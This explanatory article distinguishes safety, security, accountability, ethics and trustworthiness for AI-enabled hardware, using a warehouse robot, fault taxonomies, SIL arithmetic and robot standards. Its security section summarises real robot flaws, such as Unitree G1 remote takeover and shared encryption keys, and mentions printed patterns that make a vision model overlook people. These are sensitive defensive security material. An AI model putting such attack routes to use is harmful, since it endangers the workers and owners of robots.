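# Safety, security, accountability, ethical standards and trustworthiness as properties of AI-enabled hardware

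## AI-enabled hardware and the vocabulary of harm, faults and attacks

AI-enabled hardware is physical equipment that depends on a learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The term covers machines that sense their surroundings and act through such a model, such as a self-driving car or a surgical robot that recognises tissue. It also covers the chips that run the models, called AI accelerators, of which the best known are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Many machines contain an accelerator, while other accelerators are in data centres. Ordinary forklifts and thermostats that switch at a fixed temperature are not AI-enabled hardware.

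People who buy, build or regulate AI-enabled hardware want it to be safe, secure, accountable, ethical and trustworthy, and they often ask for all five together. These are different requirements, so a machine can meet one and fail another badly, and evidence that it meets one may be worthless for judging another.

### A robot that unloads boxes

The differences are easiest to see in a single machine, such as a robot arm on a wheeled base that unloads boxes in a warehouse. Its cameras feed a learned vision model, which runs on an AI accelerator in the base and locates boxes and people. One firm designed the accelerator, another built the robot, and a third runs the warehouse, where staff walk close to the arm.

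Machines like this are in ordinary commercial use. By December 2026, Stretch robots made by the American firm Boston Dynamics had unloaded more than 50 million boxes for customers such as DHL and Maersk, and were unloading about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Boston Dynamics' *Warehouse Robotics* describes a mobile base that holds the computer and battery, with the arm, camera mast and vacuum system on a turntable above. The arm has seven joints and can lift 50 pounds (about 23 kg), according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. The accidents and attacks in the examples that follow are invented and are not reports about Stretch.

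Of the warehouse robot, the five properties ask roughly this:

- **Safety:** can it injure someone or wreck something while it works?
- **Security:** can an outsider, or an employee who oversteps their rights, take it over, tamper with it or watch through its cameras?
- **Accountability:** when it breaks a worker's wrist, who has to explain what happened, and who pays?
- **Ethical standards:** how did the people fare who mined its metals, assembled it and now work beside it, and what does it cost the environment?
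- **Trustworthiness:** what reason does anybody have to rely on it?

Turning any of these into an exact definition takes a good deal more work, and people disagree about where some of them stop.

### What a property is true of

The bearer of a property is the thing the property is true of. Here the bearer might be a component (the accelerator), the whole robot at work in a particular building, an organisation such as the maker or the warehouse operator, or the supply chain behind them. The question about injury concerns the robot in use, and the question about who pays concerns companies. "Secure" is a different claim depending on whether it describes the chip, the robot or the firm that sends out the robot's software updates.

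*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes claims about a system's properties in a compact notation from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. The expression *E, M ⊨ P* means that the system *M* has the property *P* in the environment *E*. For a self-driving car, *M* is the car, *E* is the traffic, roads and pedestrians, and *P* might be safety. If *M* is only the learned model inside the car, Wing replaces *E* with *D*, the data on which the model has to work, including unseen data. If *M* is the chip, the claim changes again. How a proof about one component would "lift" to the system that contains it is a question Wing leaves open for research.

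A reliable accelerator is often not enough to make a robot safe. Suppose the accelerator never miscalculates, but nobody in the vision model's training pictures was kneeling. The robot then drives into a worker who has knelt to pick up a label. A robot can also be safe with an accelerator that occasionally miscalculates, if a separate laser scanner cuts power to the wheels whenever someone comes close.

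*Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), by the US National Research Council's Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness, says that trustworthiness takes "more than just assembling components that are themselves trustworthy". *Trustworthy Integrated Circuits* (2024), a review by Rama, Ayache and colleagues of what trustworthiness means for chips, calls a trustworthy chip a prerequisite for a trustworthy system. That is probably too strong, since engineers add backup parts so that a machine can work despite an unreliable one.

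Inferring what a maker is like from its machine is even harder. A company that cheats its workers can build a robot that never hurts anyone. A machine may also have more than one maker. Evertiq's *Kawasaki Robotics partners with Dexterity to advance warehouse logistics* (2026) describes a partnership in which one company contributes its industrial arm technology and the other contributes further hardware and the AI software. If such a machine drops a box on somebody, the statement "the maker is careful" could refer to either company and may be true of only one.

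### Harm, hazards and the path from fault to failure

Safety and security engineers share a small set of words, several of which mean something looser in everyday speech.

| Term | Meaning | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to property or the environment | A broken wrist, a crushed pallet |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm, usually a state of the system that can lead to it | The arm swings a heavy box while someone stands within reach |
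| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely that swing is to hit someone, and how badly |
| Fault | An abnormal condition inside a system | A memory cell in the accelerator stuck at zero |
| Failure | The loss of a required function, which a fault can cause | The vision system no longer detects people |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can exploit | A service port that accepts software from anyone |
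| Threat | A possible attack, given someone able and willing to carry it out | A dismissed contractor who knows about the port and holds a grudge |

The table leaves out a step between fault and failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call this step an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system that has not yet reached anyone who depends on it. The stuck memory cell may lie dormant for months because the vision model happens to store a zero there. When the model has to store a one, the stored number is wrong, which is an error. The next calculation may overwrite it harmlessly, but if the wrong number reaches the chip's output, the chip has failed.

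The sequence then repeats one level up, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, as Avižienis, Laprie and Randell explain in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001). The chip's failure is a fault in the vision system, the vision system's failure is a fault in the robot, and the robot's failure is a fault in the running of the warehouse. The problem may be stopped at any of these levels, so the chip's failure rate does not give the robot's injury rate.

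Identifying a fault or a failure takes judgement. Both papers define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and what counts as the cause depends on who is looking. A repair shop blames the circuit board, while a semiconductor physicist blames one worn transistor on it. Whether a system has failed is also open to dispute. A robot can meet its specification (the statement of its requirements) and still let its users down because the specification left something out. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too, and acknowledge that people may recognise it only from the consequences.

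Fields also define the same terms differently. In the 2004 taxonomy, a vulnerability is any internal fault that lets an external one do damage, so both missing radiation shielding and an open service port qualify. The taxonomy uses "threats" to cover all faults, errors and failures, while Rama and colleagues use the narrower security sense, in which a threat requires an adversary and an asset worth attacking. Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the chance that a hazard leads to harm, and security engineers use it to mean the chance of losing an asset. A thief who copies a secret key out of the accelerator causes a complete loss in security terms without hurting anyone.

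### Systematic, random and intentional faults

Faults in chips differ by origin, and the origin decides which defences work.

A systematic fault comes from a mistake in design or development. If such a mistake makes an accelerator's multiplying circuit give a wrong answer for one rare pair of numbers, every chip of that model will give the same wrong answer every time. Manufacturers often find these mistakes after production has begun and publish them in lists of "errata", which typically keep growing for as long as the processor is in use. Comparing the answers of two identical chips does not reveal the fault, because both are wrong in the same way. Dionysius Lardner recognised this problem in an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. He wrote that separate computers (then people) were a good check on each other's sums, and a better one if they worked by different methods.

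Random faults occur by chance in individual chips, as when a particle of cosmic radiation flips a stored bit or a transistor wears out early. The next write to that cell clears the flipped bit, but the worn transistor stays broken. Engineers plan for these faults using failure rates. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites figures from Meta, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. That is about one interruption per GPU every six years, counting every cause. If chips in robots behave anything like chips in data centres, a warehouse with a single robot might never see an interruption, but the maker of several thousand robots should expect them regularly.

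Silent data corruption is harder to notice than an interruption because the hardware returns a wrong result without raising an alarm. The same work reports that it affects about 1 in 1,000 machines in Meta's fleet. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) examined these wrong results by simulating faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU for more than three million simulator hours. Only a minority of the results with flipped bits had a single flipped bit, and the errors followed patterns instead of occurring independently. Testing the robot's vision model by flipping one random bit at a time therefore exposes it to an unrepresentative kind of corruption.

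An intentional fault is one caused by an attacker. Some attackers hide a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in the chip during design or manufacture. Others attack the chip while it is in use. Rowhammer, for example, reads certain rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this attack on NVIDIA GPUs, where the flipped bits cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

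A bit flip caused by an attacker can be physically identical to one caused by a cosmic ray. But radiation flips bits regardless of what they store, whereas an attacker can look for the bit whose flip does the most damage and choose when to flip it. A failure rate measured under radiation therefore can't be used to estimate how often an attack will succeed.

Deliberate design omissions fit the scheme awkwardly. A chip designer may leave out a protective circuit to save money or make the chip faster, and Avižienis and colleagues class this as a deliberate but non-malicious fault. The fault is in every copy of the chip, so it belongs with the systematic faults, but calling it a mistake is misleading because the designer chose it.

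### From fault tolerance to trustworthy AI

The oldest part of this vocabulary dealt only with accidents. The electronic computers of the late 1940s had such unreliable parts that their builders doubled circuits and compared the results, or tripled them and took a majority vote. John von Neumann, Claude Shannon and others developed the theory of building reliable logic from less reliable components. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined that theory with practical methods of detecting errors and recovering from them, under the name "fault-tolerant systems".

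Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, chose the word dependability for the whole subject. His 1985 version covered little more than reliability (whether a system keeps working) and availability (whether it is ready when someone needs it). The term came to mean the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". A 1992 book by Laprie and colleagues made the important change, adding security to the attributes of dependability and malicious acts to the list of faults. Meanwhile, security specialists, who had concentrated on confidentiality (keeping information from people with no right to it), began to give more weight to integrity (stopping those people from altering it) and to availability, which was already part of dependability.

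By the end of the 1990s, "trustworthy" was in use as a rival term. *Trust in Cyberspace* applied it to a networked system that does what is required, and nothing else, despite disruptions, operators' errors and attacks. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell compared the two concepts and judged them essentially equivalent. The Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness also observed that the market had responded best on qualities such as reliability, which buyers can evaluate, and less well on security, where the exposure is hard to quantify.

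Government and industry money followed. The US National Science Foundation began a series of research programmes on trusted computing in 2001, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. In the memo, reproduced in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates described trustworthiness as much broader than security and applied it to everything from individual chips to global internet services. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) lists the programme's four pillars as security, privacy, reliability and business practices. The first three describe Microsoft's products and the last describes the company itself, so "trustworthy" now applied to both.

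AI lengthened the lists of properties expected of a trustworthy system. Wing names six that trustworthy computing had gathered over two decades (reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability) and adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethics, with room for "others, yet to be identified". The lists grew partly because learned models are probabilistic and depend on their data, so good test results may not carry over to new situations. Wing also warns that some of the additions, including transparency and ethics, may never be defined mathematically, in which case no one could prove that a system has them.

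The lists have since diverged. A 2022 vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC lists fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness, which it links to meeting expectations verifiably. Rama and colleagues reduce these to four for chips: correct functionality, reliability, security and safety. They include accountability only as an aspect of how well the developer runs its development process. For AI, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the British research programme RAI UK, describes an emerging consensus on seven properties, none of which is among the four for chips: transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness.

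Both also omit the materials. In the conference talk *Responsible AI in the Hardware Ecosystem*, Winter (2025) argues that work on responsible AI concentrates on data and algorithms and pays less attention to hardware. Winter also raises the sourcing of rare earth elements and the power that AI systems draw. Wing's two questions under "ethical" are whether the data was collected ethically and whether the outcome will be used ethically, and neither covers mining or chip manufacturing.

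## Safety as freedom from unacceptable harm

Defining safety as the absence of harm is little use for the warehouse robot, though people use the word this way in everyday speech and some writers on aviation have defined safety as the absence of accidents. An arm strong enough to lift a 23 kg box is strong enough to break a wrist, so no working version of the robot could be certain to meet this definition. The definition would also count a robot as safe if it had avoided harm only by luck. If the stopping circuit burns out in January and nobody steps in front of the arm until December, the robot has done no harm for eleven months, but few people would call it safe.

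Engineers therefore require that risk be limited rather than eliminated, and so do courts. The lead opinion in a 1980 US Supreme Court case about workplace benzene held that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free.

### Who decides what is tolerable

The *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a glossary from the international AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, contains two definitions of safety. The first, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The second, from ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard on software development, is the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment.

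The Guide 51 and 12207 definitions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the robot's arm swings a heavy box while someone stands within reach, but a well-tested stopping function makes injury very unlikely. Under Guide 51, the robot is safe if the remaining risk is tolerable. Under 12207, its safety depends on whether that person already counts as endangered. The 12207 definition is also easy to satisfy by narrowing the defined conditions. For example, a maker could specify that the robot is for warehouses where nobody kneels. The robot might then be safe under those conditions but dangerous in most real warehouses.

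The difficulty with Guide 51 is the word "tolerable". Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines *tolerable risk* (2013) as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A robot can therefore stop being safe without changing, if society becomes less willing to accept the risk of injuries such as crushed fingers.

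In practice, a regulator, a standards committee or the maker's own engineers have to decide how much risk from a robot is acceptable, and such limits differ between dangers. In aviation the limit may be fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Motet (2017) gives as an example of safety as a threshold. SFRP (2022), the French radiation protection society, cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sets different limits on individual risk from cancer-causing chemicals depending on how many people are exposed. For electrical energy storage, the IEC advises defining intolerable risk case by case.

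The person who decides how much risk is acceptable may also not be the person at risk. A faster robot arm earns money for the warehouse operator but can break a worker's wrist. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Blokland and Reniers, 2020) allows for such differences by defining safety as a condition in which negative effects on someone's objectives are unlikely, since objectives vary from person to person. This definition explains why the operator and the worker disagree, but it is too broad for judging a machine because a late delivery also has a negative effect on someone's objectives.

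Another problem with defining safety by what people accept is that a benefit can make a risk worth taking without making it any smaller. Someone who runs into a burning warehouse to pull out a colleague may be taking an acceptable risk, but is not safe. SFRP notes that Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, which makes it easy to present a profitable risk as a safe one. A more careful assessor would decide how much danger to the worker is tolerable before considering the profit from the robot.

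### Uncertainty about the risk itself

Risk analysts often turn "probability combined with severity" into a single number, the expected harm:

*R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ*

Here each *p* is the probability of one kind of accident and each *s* is its severity. The formula needs a common scale for severity, so somebody must decide how many broken wrists are as bad as one death. Many analysts avoid this decision by counting only deaths.

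The Swedish philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety is more than a low value of *R*, even if everyone agrees on the scale, because the probabilities are estimates and some estimates are much better than others. Suppose the robot could have either of two stopping systems. One uses relays that factories have relied on for thirty years, and its estimated rate of dangerous failure is two per ten million hours. The other is a new design with an estimated rate of one per ten million hours, based on a short trial and a computer simulation. The new system has the lower calculated risk, but it is reasonable to consider the old one safer. On this analysis, safety falls as the harm becomes worse or more probable, and as people become less sure of either.

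In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk is an estimate. Möller instead proposes an "intersubjective" concept, which in practice means the best judgement the relevant experts can reach together.

One reply is that engineers can include their doubt in the probability. Suppose an engineer calculates 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is eleven times the calculated figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a mistake. If engineers can always do this sum, safety needs no third ingredient.

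But the sum depends on the 1%, and it is hard to see how an engineer would get that number. Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that calculations in general cannot easily correct for the possibility that they are wrong. Some relevant factors also have no meaningful probability before a product is in use. For example, drivers with better brakes have been known to drive faster or brake later, and warehouse staff who trust a robot's stopping function may walk closer to its arm.

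Hansson gives the example of the *Titanic*, which carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its builders believed that watertight compartments made it unsinkable. If a shipbuilder now produced a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, an analysis might show that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would still include them, since the analysis may be wrong and an error would be disastrous. The same reasoning favours keeping a laser scanner on the warehouse robot even if tests suggest that its cameras almost never miss a person.

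An engineer can accept the need for lifeboats without accepting the theory used to justify them, since even a low probability of harm may be enough reason for someone who cares a great deal about safety to add a barrier. For hardware that depends on learned models, however, the uncertainty in the estimated probability of harm is often larger than the estimate itself, so a safety claim that gives only the estimate omits the more important information.

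### Functional safety and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly. It includes a laser scanner that cuts a robot's power when someone comes close, because the scanner has to work at the right moment. Rounded corners also make a robot safer, but passively, so they are not part of functional safety.

IEC 61508, the main general standard for electronic protective functions, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that act continuously or more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone, so a scanner failure that stops a robot unnecessarily does not count.

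| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of continuous running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a function, such as "stop when a person comes within two metres". Strictly speaking, a robot as a whole cannot be SIL 2, although advertisements sometimes suggest it can.

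Suppose a risk assessment requires SIL 2 for the warehouse robot's stopping function. The function has three stages: the laser scanner detects a person, a safety controller decides to stop, and two contactors (heavy switches) cut power to the motors so that spring-loaded brakes close. All three stages must work, so the function's failure rate is the sum of theirs. The figures here are invented but plausible.

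- The scanner fails dangerously 1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour.
- The controller fails dangerously 1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour.
- Each contactor sticks closed 1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Either one can cut the power alone, so this stage fails only if both stick.

If the contactors fail independently and the robot tests them after every 16 hours of running, both stick at a negligible rate of roughly (10⁻⁶)² × 16, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. But the contactors are the same model from the same factory, and a single power surge could weld both shut. If 5% of contactor failures have a shared cause, those failures add 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about three thousand times the rate from independent failures. The total for the function is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within SIL 2.

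A robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would suffer such a failure about once in 1,600 years. A maker with 5,000 of these robots in use should expect about three failures a year. A failure can injure someone only if the arm moves towards a person before anyone notices the fault.

The sum covers only random hardware failures. Systematic faults, such as a programming mistake in the controller, have no useful hourly rate. IEC 61508 addresses them by prescribing how engineers specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter methods at higher SILs. A SIL claim therefore needs evidence that engineers followed these methods, as well as a calculated failure rate. A trial run can't easily confirm that rate, because it would take millions of hours.

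### Reliable and unsafe, unreliable and safe

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has long objected to treating safety as a kind of reliability. Reliability was a convenient stand-in for safety when machines were simple and most accidents began with a broken part. Software has made systems so complicated that accidents can happen even when every part meets its requirements.

An aircraft's automatic brakes can fail to engage even when the sensors and computer work correctly. The computer must not brake in the air, so it waits for signs of touchdown, one of which is that the wheels are spinning. On a very wet runway, the tyres may slide over the water without turning. The sensors then accurately report that the wheels are not spinning, so better sensors would not help. The computer follows its rule for an aircraft in flight, and the aircraft runs down the runway without braking.

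The opposite case, a machine that is unreliable but safe, is more familiar. A warehouse robot that stops for every shadow and has to restart twenty times a shift is unreliable, but it is not going to break anyone's wrist. If the staff lose patience and tape over its scanner to get the boxes unloaded, however, it becomes unsafe as well.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on the machine. A robot on a wide wheeled base can stop safely almost anywhere, but an aircraft in flight can't, so an unreliable aircraft engine is itself a safety problem.

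### Harm without a fault

In Leveson's wet runway example, the requirements were at fault because nobody had written a rule for that situation. When a learned model fails, there may be no rule to correct. For example, a vision model can fail to recognise a kneeling worker even though every component works.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the car industry's standard for the "safety of the intended functionality". This means freedom from unreasonable risk when the equipment has no fault but its design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual posture, that expose a weakness in the design. They reduce the risk from the conditions they know about, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that few dangerous ones remain. The standard covers road vehicles, but low sun at a loading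 dock can expose the same kind of weakness in a robot.

A robot can miss people more often than the limits on failure rates allow, even when no component has failed. Suppose the maker drops the laser scanner to save money and relies on the vision model to detect people. If the model misses one person in 10,000 and somebody comes near the robot ten times an hour, it will miss someone about once every 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ times per hour. That is a thousand times the highest rate that SIL 2 allows.

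The figure also depends on where the robot works. In a warehouse with labels at knee height, people kneel all day, and the same model will miss far more of them. A second camera running the same model adds little, because it is likely to miss the same people. The next video frame may not help either, since the worker is still kneeling in it. Engineers can reasonably treat a contactor's failures as random over time, but a model's mistakes cluster in particular situations, and no one has a complete list of those situations.

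The usual rules for software do not fill the gap either. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, points out that the methods for building AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Developers therefore cannot show compliance in the usual way and need alternative safety arguments. The IET recommends using an AI system only in settings where someone has validated it, so validating the warehouse robot requires inspecting the warehouse where it will work.

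### Why a chip's certificate rests on assumptions

An accelerator has no moving parts and will hurt few people by itself. The dangers arise in the machine around it, and the chip's designer usually does not know whether that will be a robot, a car or an infusion pump. Chip makers still want safety certificates, because their customers would otherwise have to examine the circuits themselves.

A chip maker that doesn't know what machine its chip will go into can assume a use. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, calls a part developed this way a "safety element out of context". The chip maker writes down its assumptions about the machine, designs the chip to fit them, and gives them to the customer in a safety manual. For a robot's accelerator, the assumptions might be that a separate circuit will detect within a tenth of a second that the chip has frozen, that the robot will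 run the chip's self-test at every start, and that the robot will stop when the chip signals an error.

The certificate therefore supports the claim that the chip's random failures and design mistakes will not exceed a stated level if the assumptions hold. The robot's builder has to check those assumptions. Without that check, the certificate is worthless for that robot, even though nothing is wrong with the chip. The certificate also does not cover the vision model's blind spots.

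### Safety standards for robots

Robot standards divide the work in a similar way. The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the main safety standard for industrial robots, treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025), because most of its hazards arise only once it has a gripper, a task and a workplace. A companion standard, ISO 10218-2, covers equipping and installing the robot for its task. Neither standard is meant for robots used among the general public.

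These standards do not fully cover the warehouse robot because it has wheels. ISO acknowledged in a proposal for new work that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. An ISO group has prepared a working draft of a standard for industrial mobile robots. The United States already has one, R15.08. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes separate parts for the robot, its integration into a larger system and, since 2026, the user's duties.

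Robots that balance actively, such as two-legged humanoids, are even harder to make safe. The warehouse robot's stopping function is based on the assumption that cutting the power reduces danger, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person it was supposed to avoid. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. The standard was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and it will not apply outside industry, including in homes and hospitals. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

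China has moved faster on humanoids. Its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend that a humanoid near people move no faster than 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. They also call for a single arm to grasp a rigid object successfully in at least 90% of attempts. The speed limit concerns safety and the grasping rate concerns reliability, and a robot could easily meet only one of them. Mandatory standards on mechanical and electrical safety are at an earlier stage. In December 2026, the industry ministry opened a week of public comment on plans to draft them, according to the news agency Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026).

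None of this settles how to judge the learned model inside a robot. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside a protective function, conventional protective functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design protective functions. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, which will come in its successor, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1 of TS 22440, specifies that engineers are to use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026.

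If the warehouse robot uses the laser scanner, most of the safety argument concerns the scanner, a controller and two contactors. A maker that replaces the scanner with cameras has to justify the model itself.

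## Security as protection against deliberate, unauthorised acts

The failure rate calculated for the warehouse robot's stopping function, about one dangerous failure in 1,600 years, holds only if nobody tries to make the function fail. A dismissed contractor who can still log in to the safety controller might switch it off. Security is protection against such deliberate, unauthorised acts. Standards bodies have defined security in several ways, and an attack that counts as a security failure under one definition may not count under another.

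### Three definitions in the standards

One definition of security covers only data. The glossary from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 takes it from the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, a software quality standard. Under it, a product is secure to the degree that it protects information so that people and other products have access to data appropriate to their level of authorisation. In the warehouse, the manager may watch the robot's camera footage, a technician may change its settings, and a passer-by may do neither.

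ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for managing information security, instead defines security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, without mentioning attackers. Under this definition, a technician who wipes the robot's map by mistake destroys its integrity, as does a cosmic ray that flips a bit in it, although most people would call these accidents rather than security failures.

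The third definition of security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to damage a system. The wording goes back to ISO 28000, a 2007 standard on supply-chain security, which covered damage both to and by the supply chain. ISO and IEC's 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness applies the definition to systems in general but covers only damage to them.

| Attack on the robot | Data access by authorisation | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Resistance to intentional damage |
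|---|---|---|---|
| A rival copies the camera footage | Covered | Covered | Missed, unless copying counts as damage |
| An intruder alters the vision model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Someone jams the wireless link so that the robot stops | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| Someone puts up a printed pattern that makes the vision model overlook people | Missed | Doubtful | Covered |
| Someone smashes the camera mast | Missed | Doubtful | Covered |
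| An intruder steers the arm into a worker | Covered if commands count as data | Covered if commands count as information | Missed if the robot itself is undamaged |

Definitions of security based on information do not easily cover the printed pattern. The attacker never logs in and does not read or change any files. The camera records the pattern accurately and completely, but the model produces the wrong output from it. Attacks like this are specific to hardware that depends on a learned model, so a definition that misses them is a poor fit for the robot.

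The last row of the table describes the most serious attack, but the definition that mentions damage, read literally, does not cover it. For AI-enabled hardware, it makes sense to restore the word "by" and to count stolen data as damage. Security is then protection against deliberate, unauthorised acts, whether they take information, harm the machine or turn it against people. This definition does not specify who the attacker is or who decides what they may do.

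### The assumed attacker

Nobody can build a robot that is secure against everyone, so engineers start with a threat model, which describes the attacker they have in mind, including that person's access, knowledge and budget. Without a threat model, "secure" has no definite meaning. The warehouse robot might be secure against a visitor with a phone but not against a technician with a key to its cabinet, or a government that can buy an identical robot and study it for a year.

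In July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots, unless the Department of War grants an exemption. Most electronic devices need this approval before anyone can import or sell them. National security agencies had warned that hostile parties could use data from the robots to watch Americans, or could take control of the robots remotely. This threat model is broad because it has to include the manufacturer, or at least a government that can put pressure on it. However, the ban depends on where a robot is made, which is a poor guide to how easily a stranger can break into it. Foreign models that the FCC had already approved can also still be sold.

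Threat models also go out of date. Many have assumed that finding a flaw takes months of specialist work, which is less true now that AI models can find flaws by themselves. In December 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models, given a program's code and no hints, had found 11 of 21 known past bugs. The models also found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

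The same article gives the first figures from a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, which a group called the Robotic Hacking Community launched that week. An attacker could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth, and only eight required touching the hardware. Among the 255 flaws specific to robots, the group could confirm a fix for only half. These figures count flaws that researchers looked for and published, not attacks, and wireless flaws may be easier to look for. Still, a threat model that considers only people who can touch the robot is probably too narrow.

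### Who counts as authorised

A technician and an intruder may send identical commands to update the robot's software. The robot distinguishes them through authentication, which establishes who is sending the command, and authorisation, which establishes whether that person is allowed to send it.

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme described two ways to take complete control of the computer that moves the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. One started over Bluetooth and needed a secret key belonging to the robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a valid account because it did not check whether the account holder owned the robot.

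Laflamme says that a hacked G1 could pass the attack on to the next one in range, but tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

Other makers have left similar gaps. Each Shark robot vacuum carried a genuine digital certificate, but its permissions were so broad that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to command others. The maker has since fixed this. In one version of its controller app, the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, checked neither identity nor permissions, so anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch through its cameras or trigger its emergency stop.

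In all these cases the maker and the owner would agree that the stranger had no right of access, but they may disagree about the maker's own access. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) assessed a Unitree G1 by analysing its software, recording its network traffic and testing its Bluetooth setup. During a ten-minute recording, the robot sent a report to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its user. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and covered the battery, the robot's posture, the force and temperature at every joint, and which services were running. Whether these reports are routine maintenance or a leak depends on whether Unitree or the owner decides who may have the information.

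The paper calls the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, but its evidence does not fully support this. The G1 had internal channels for sound, video and maps of its surroundings, but the researchers could not confirm that it sent any of these to the servers. Their traffic figures are hard to reconcile. A 4.5-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, while the paper gives roughly a million bits per second for the main connection. Either the larger figure is a brief peak, or the connection carried much traffic that the researchers did not identify.

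Their other findings are breaches under any rule. Every G1 had the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot had them for all. A flaw in the Wi-Fi setup also let someone within Bluetooth range take complete control. Makris and Finisterre had independently found this flaw, which also affected Unitree's H1 humanoid and two of its four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, rates its severity 7.3 out of 10.

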